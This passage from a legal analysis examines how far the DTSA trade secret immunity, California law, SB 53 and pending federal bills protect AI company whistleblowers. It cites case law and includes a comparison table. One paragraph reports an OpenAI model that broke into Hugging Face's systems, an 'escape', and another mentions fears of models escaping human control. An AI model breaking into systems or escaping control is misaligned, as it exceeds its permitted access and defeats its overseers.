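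The contract ruling is encouraging for employees, but Calabrese relied on the fact that Clearsulting's employment agreement incorporated the DTSA immunity when he held that the firm could not sue over the protected disclosure. An employee whose NDA lacks such a clause would have to argue that the statute itself defeats the contract claim, although the statute refers only to liability under trade secret law.

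The DTSA's notice rule therefore matters more than its mild penalty suggests, because a company that puts the notice in its contracts may also be giving employees a defense to a contract claim. It is uncertain whether every notice would have this effect. A clause that only informs employees about the statute is arguably not a promise to extend the same protection to contract claims.

The immunity did not protect Pircio from the federal computer access claim, because Calabrese read the statute as leaving such claims available. The claim failed because the federal appeals court for Ohio had already limited the anti-hacking law to conduct resembling hacking, as the Supreme Court did more broadly three months later in *Van Buren*. An employee who logs in after being fired still takes a larger risk than one who opens the same file while employed, because the company can say that all permission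 had ended. State computer crime laws may also be broader than the federal law. The Ohio offense covers going beyond one's authority, and Calabrese left that claim for a state court.

The Ohio case did not involve a conversion claim, so *Loftus* remains the main warning about such claims. Menell responded that once a judge dismisses the trade secret claims, a state-law conversion claim no longer has a basis for being in federal court. That would have ended Unum's federal case, but Unum could still have sued again in a Massachusetts court. Pircio would also have had to start again in state court with his own claims against Clearsulting, for wrongful termination and violation of Ohio's whistleblower statute.

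### What has separated the winners from the losers

Troutman Pepper's *Seven Steps to Address Trade Secret Misappropriation by Whistleblowers* attributes three of the employers' early successes, including *Loftus* and *Argos*, partly to timing. The companies sued first, and their complaints did not include the facts the employee needed to establish immunity. FirstEnergy and Clearsulting also sued first, but they attached the letter that defeated their claims. Other companies are unlikely to attach such a letter, but a judge may still consider it if the complaint refers to it and it is central to the claims.

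The quantity of documents matters mainly because a large collection is hard to connect to one suspected violation. In *Thermo Fisher v. Arthur* (2023), a federal court in Missouri refused to dismiss a claim against a man who had kept thousands of documents when "only a fraction" arguably concerned the violations he alleged, according to WilmerHale. Christian's 22,000 pages did not harm her because a court had ordered their production. An AI company employee who gives a lawyer one evaluation report and the published safety commitment it seems to contradict would be in a much better position than one who copies a whole research directory and sorts through it later.

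Courts have also considered where the documents went. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio contrasted Pircio's case with two in which employees had sent confidential files to their personal email accounts. In *Garcia v. Vertical Screen* (2020), the judge could not tell whether the employee had given the files to a lawyer. In *1-800 Remodel v. Bodor* (2018), a California case, the employee had complained to a state agency, but it was unclear what the complaints concerned and whether she had made them in confidence. Neither judge dismissed the employer's claim. In *Sorensen v. Polukoff*, which involved suspected health care fraud, a federal court in Utah protected the disclosures to a lawyer and the Department of Justice, but not the alleged use of the same information to attract patients and encourage malpractice suits.

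No federal appeals court appears to have decided how the immunity works. The Tenth Circuit could have decided the question in *Sorensen* but ruled on other grounds. Courts also appear to have issued no rulings on the immunity in 2025, though trial court orders are easy to miss. None of the cases described here involved an AI company, and it is unclear whether any court has considered the immunity in a dispute between an AI company and an employee.

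In a criminal case, a person who wants assurance before any charges must get it from prosecutors, and WilmerHale notes that the local U.S. attorney's office has full discretion over whether to give it. In March 2024 the office for northern California, which includes San Francisco, began a pilot program offering agreements not to prosecute people who voluntarily report certain crimes, including intellectual property theft by companies. Participants must give substantial help to the investigation and admit any crimes of their own. The program could help an employee who took part in a company's crimes, but not one who knows only that a model is dangerous.

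## What the immunity leaves out and what AI whistleblower laws would add

An employee who meets every condition in section 1833(b) is safe from claims under trade secret law and from little else. The immunity has four main gaps:

- It does not cover reports of a danger that breaks no law.
- It does not stop the company from dismissing the employee or retaliating in other ways.
- It does not expressly override NDAs or non-disparagement agreements.
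- It does not cover disclosure to the public.

The first gap matters most for AI. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) illustrate it with the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems. They think it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw the escape and warned the government.

Employees have to rely on other laws for protection against retaliation. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* says that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect staff of publicly traded companies, but only if their report concerns securities violations or shareholder fraud. Courts in many states also forbid dismissals that violate a clearly established public policy. According to LawAI, even a lawyer often can't predict whether that rule will apply.

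### The immunity and the letter's four requests

The "Right to Warn" signatories wanted promises from companies, so a statute about liability was unlikely to match their requests closely. The immunity does not help with their first request, that companies stop using agreements that forbid criticism and stop taking vested equity as a penalty. Most criticism reveals no trade secret, and a company can enforce a non-disparagement agreement without relying on trade secret law.

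The immunity comes closest to the second request, for an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organization. An employee can have a lawyer pass a report to a regulator without naming its source, and the statute's word "indirectly" seems to allow this. But nobody has to set up a channel, and the independent organization is not a permitted recipient. (A report to the company's own board does not normally need the immunity, because the secret stays inside the company.)

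The third request was for freedom to raise concerns in public, with an exception for trade secrets. An engineer who says publicly that a model's safeguards are weak, without revealing a trade secret, is not liable under trade secret law but may still breach an NDA. The fourth request was that companies not punish people who publish confidential information after other processes have failed. The immunity does not protect an employee who publishes a trade secret, even if an agency has ignored the employee's confidential report for a year.

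### California's two statutes

California Labor Code section 1102.5 provides some of the protection against retaliation that the immunity lacks. It covers employees in every industry who have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation of a federal or state statute, or of a federal, state or local regulation. They can report to a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate. If the company punishes an employee within 90 days of a report, California law presumes retaliation unless the company rebuts the presumption.

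Under subdivision (g), an exception that AI employees could easily miss, section 1102.5 does not apply to company rules that protect trade secret information, or to an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of that information. A company could therefore dismiss someone for giving test results to an agency and argue that section 1102.5 does not protect the employee. The employee's best reply would be that a disclosure covered by the federal immunity does not violate confidentiality in the sense meant by subdivision (g). A court might well accept this, since otherwise California would allow companies to punish reports that Congress meant to encourage. If so, the immunity would indirectly help an employee keep a job as well as avoid a lawsuit.

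SB 53's transparency duties give employees more violations to report, and the law also has its own whistleblower rules. These protect reports that the company has broken SB 53, and reports of a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk", even if no law has been broken. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few ways listed in the law.

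The rules also cover few people. A "covered employee" is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs the training servers and happens to see an alarming result would probably not qualify, and a contractor would not. An earlier version of the bill, which LawAI analyzed, protected contractors as well as employees but set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. The legislature later lowered the threshold but protected fewer people.

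The narrowness of that class matters mainly when the reported danger breaks no law. An engineer outside it who reports a breach of SB 53 can still use section 1102.5, because SB 53 is a state statute. SB 53 goes further than the federal immunity on contracts and reporting channels. It bars developers from making or enforcing contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports, and it requires large developers to give those employees an anonymous internal channel, which is part of what the letter's second request sought.

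### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or AI WPA, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide. It would cover reports of a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security weakness that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology, or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. A whistleblower must reasonably believe that the report describes one of these, but does not have to be right.

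The danger standard comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the appeals court that hears most of those employees' cases told judges to consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. In Bullock and Arnold's cyberattack example, the evaluators expect attacks to cause tens of millions of dollars in damage, and the company is releasing the model now. That danger would probably qualify under the AI WPA, even though the damage is far below SB 53's financial threshold. An employee who fears that a later generation of models will escape human control would have a weaker case. Bullock and Arnold expect the bill would not protect reports of highly speculative future harms.

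Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to delete the words about failing to respond appropriately. They argue that no other federal whistleblower law has these words, and that a whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response. This somewhat overstates the burden, since a reasonable belief in both is enough. But an employee who tells a supervisor about a danger the same afternoon they discover it can hardly believe that the company has already failed to respond, so the earliest warning, which is often the most useful, might be unprotected.

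An employee who suffers retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to federal court if the Secretary had not decided within 180 days. The employee would have to show that the report contributed to the retaliation. An employee who won would be reinstated and receive double back pay with interest, plus compensation that includes legal costs. The bill does not mention equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent in equity. They think an employee could probably recover vested equity under the bill, but they consider the law on unvested equity unsettled.

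No contract could waive the rights the bill creates. Bullock and Arnold think this clearly resolves the problem of NDAs, and it mostly would for reports to an agency or to Congress. But the bill gives no right to criticize a company in public, so a non-disparagement agreement could still forbid that, and the letter's first request would remain largely unmet. Gitau and colleagues point out that an employee who doesn't know a clause is void may obey it. They propose banning the clauses themselves, with a ban modeled on the SEC's rule.

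Staff of outside testing organizations would generally have no protection against the developer whose model they test, because the developer does not employ them. The AI WPA also does not list attorneys among the recipients of protected disclosures. An employee fired for consulting a lawyer would therefore have no express protection under the bill, although the DTSA immunity would protect the employee from a trade secret claim over the same conversation.

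### Section 113 of the Great American AI Act draft

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a June 2 discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Section 113 copies most of the AI WPA, including the recipients, the remedies and the ban on waivers, but it defines an "AI violation" only as a violation of federal law, or of related rules and regulations, connected with developing, deploying or operating AI. It omits the AI WPA's clauses about dangers and security weaknesses, although Obernolte had earlier cosponsored that bill's House companion.

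A cross-reference may restore the danger standard. Section 113 also protects "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under paragraphs (8) and (9) of 5 U.S.C. 2302(b), the part of the Whistleblower Protection Act that contains the words "substantial and specific danger". The word "other" suggests that the drafters meant to cover more than violations of federal AI law, and a court would be reluctant to treat the whole phrase as meaningless.

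This reading has two difficulties. Paragraph (8) concerns disclosures by federal employees and applicants for federal jobs, so a company could argue that its own staff cannot make a disclosure "under" it. Paragraph (8) also covers gross mismanagement and gross waste of funds. If section 113 imported all of that, it would protect reports of gross mismanagement at any private company, even reports unrelated to AI. A court might doubt that Congress meant to do so much with a cross-reference. The reading that includes dangers seems slightly better, but employees should not have to risk their jobs on it, and adding a sentence to the definition would settle the question.

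The draft would also change what counts as a violation. It would create federal transparency duties and require large developers to hire licensed auditors. Both sets of duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, while section 113 has no expiry date. Auditors could demand access to a developer's staff and unredacted records, but section 113 does not list them among the recipients of a protected report.

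Section 121 would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. It exempts generally applicable laws, so Labor Code section 1102.5 would survive. SB 53's whistleblower rules are more vulnerable because they apply only to frontier developers, though California could argue that they regulate employment rather than the development of models.

| Law | What may be reported | To whom | Who is covered | Protection from trade secret claims | Protection from retaliation | Effect on contracts |
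|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTSA immunity (in force) | Suspected violation of any law | Government officials and attorneys, in confidence | Any individual | Yes | No | Requires a notice, but does not expressly bar contract claims |
| Labor Code 1102.5 (in force) | Violation of a statute or regulation | Government agencies, supervisors, colleagues who can investigate | Employees in California | No, and has an exception for trade secrets | Yes | Bars rules and policies against reporting |
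| SB 53 (in force) | Breach of SB 53, or danger from a catastrophic risk | State attorney general, federal authorities, supervisors, some colleagues | Frontier developers' employees who handle critical safety risks | No | Yes | Bars contracts that prevent protected reports |
| AI WPA (bill) | AI-related breach of federal law, poor response to a substantial and specific danger, security weakness | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors, colleagues who can act | Current and former employees and independent contractors | No | Yes | Rights cannot be waived |
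| Section 113 (draft) | AI-related breach of federal law, and arguably dangers | Same as AI WPA | Same as AI WPA | No | Yes | Rights cannot be waived |

### Can a "lawful" report contain a trade secret?

Both federal proposals protect only a "lawful act" of providing information. Suppose an employee who suspects no violation of law sends test results containing trade secrets to an agency to warn that a model is dangerous, and the company fires the employee. The AI WPA covers the subject of the report and its recipient. But the DTSA immunity does not apply without a suspected violation, so the company could sue the employee for misappropriation. It could also argue that the disclosure was not a "lawful act" and that the AI WPA therefore did not forbid the firing.

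The employee would have some good answers. Congress would be unlikely to protect reports of dangers that break no law, only to withdraw the protection whenever a report contained evidence, and courts try to avoid readings that defeat a law's purpose. The bill's ban on waivers may also help, because disclosing a secret is misappropriation only if the person had a duty to keep it. That duty often comes from an NDA, which could not waive the employee's rights under the bill. This argument is partly circular, however, because those rights cover only lawful acts. Employees can also owe a duty of secrecy without signing anything. The employee could also claim that the trade secret lawsuit was itself retaliation.

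These arguments might save the employee's retaliation claim, but the company could still bring a trade secret claim, because neither the U.S. Senate bill nor section 113 of the U.S. House draft grants immunity from one. Section 113 has a further weakness because paragraph (8) of the federal employees' law generally excludes disclosures "specifically prohibited by law", and a company could argue that trade secret law is such a prohibition.

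Congress would have to close this gap, because a state can limit its own trade secret law but not liability under a federal statute. Congress could amend section 1833(b) to cover reporting or investigating "a suspected violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", which would apply to every industry. It could instead add a narrower immunity for AI to the AI WPA. Gitau and colleagues propose twelve amendments to the bill, but none would make either change.

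Until then, employees are safer describing the danger without the secret details and letting the agency ask for the documents. The immunity would probably cover a confidential reply if the agency was investigating a possible violation. But an agency with few technical staff may not pursue a vague warning.

### Secrecy and safety

The case for keeping these protections narrow is that secrets could leak to rivals, which LawAI thinks would discourage investment in research, and dangerous knowledge could spread. Confidential reports to the government carry much less of either risk. The AI WPA protects only reports to officials or within the company, a limit Bullock and Arnold consider sensible. Like the letter's signatories, Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, said that technology companies know far more about their products' risks than regulators do (statement from Coons's office, 2025).

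Unlike the DTSA immunity, the AI WPA does not require employees to report in confidence. An employee could send technical details to any member of Congress, who could reveal them on the floor without being sued because the Constitution protects what members say there. The DTSA immunity covers reports to any local official in the country, but few town halls can securely store the details of a dangerous capability. LawAI suggests a hotline or a designated government office with experience handling sensitive information. If Congress extended the immunity to dangers that break no law, limiting those reports to such an office would answer most of the companies' objection. The companies would still have to trust the office's security, but they already have to trust the recipient's security when an employee reports a suspected crime.

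Gitau and colleagues would protect disclosure to the public if official channels had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious. This is close to the letter's fourth request. They describe such protection as unprecedented in the United States, which is true of most private-sector law, but federal employees have had something like it for decades. In *Chambers*, a police chief had spoken to *The Washington Post*, and the court eventually held that the law protected her statements about traffic safety.

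A right to go public as a last resort would put pressure on agencies and companies to act on confidential reports. However, the proposal excludes only classified information, which may not include instructions for defeating a model's safeguards. A safer version would protect employees who disclose that a danger exists and that the company has failed to deal with it, but would not protect disclosure of technical details that would help someone exploit the danger. The public would then sometimes be unable to check an employee's claim. That seems acceptable when the details could help people build weapons, but much less so when they would only embarrass the company.

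### Where the federal proposals stand

The AI WPA has support from both parties but has made little formal progress. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists seven Senate sponsors and no action since May 15, 2025, when the bill was introduced and referred to the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chair to support the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. The House companion is H.R. 3460.

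In June 2026, Grassley and Coons tried another route by submitting amendment 6115 to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The Congressional Record (2026) for June 24 shows that the Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table", which left it available for a later vote and did not reject it. It was one of more than 200 amendments to the bill listed that day. Sayidali and colleagues describe its protections as nearly identical to the AI WPA's and thought the amendment gave those protections their best chance of a vote. They also say the amendment added contractors, but the AI WPA already covered independent contractors.

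In August 2026 the Great American AI Act was still a draft, and neither the AI WPA nor the amendment had become law. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its supporters would have to introduce it again.
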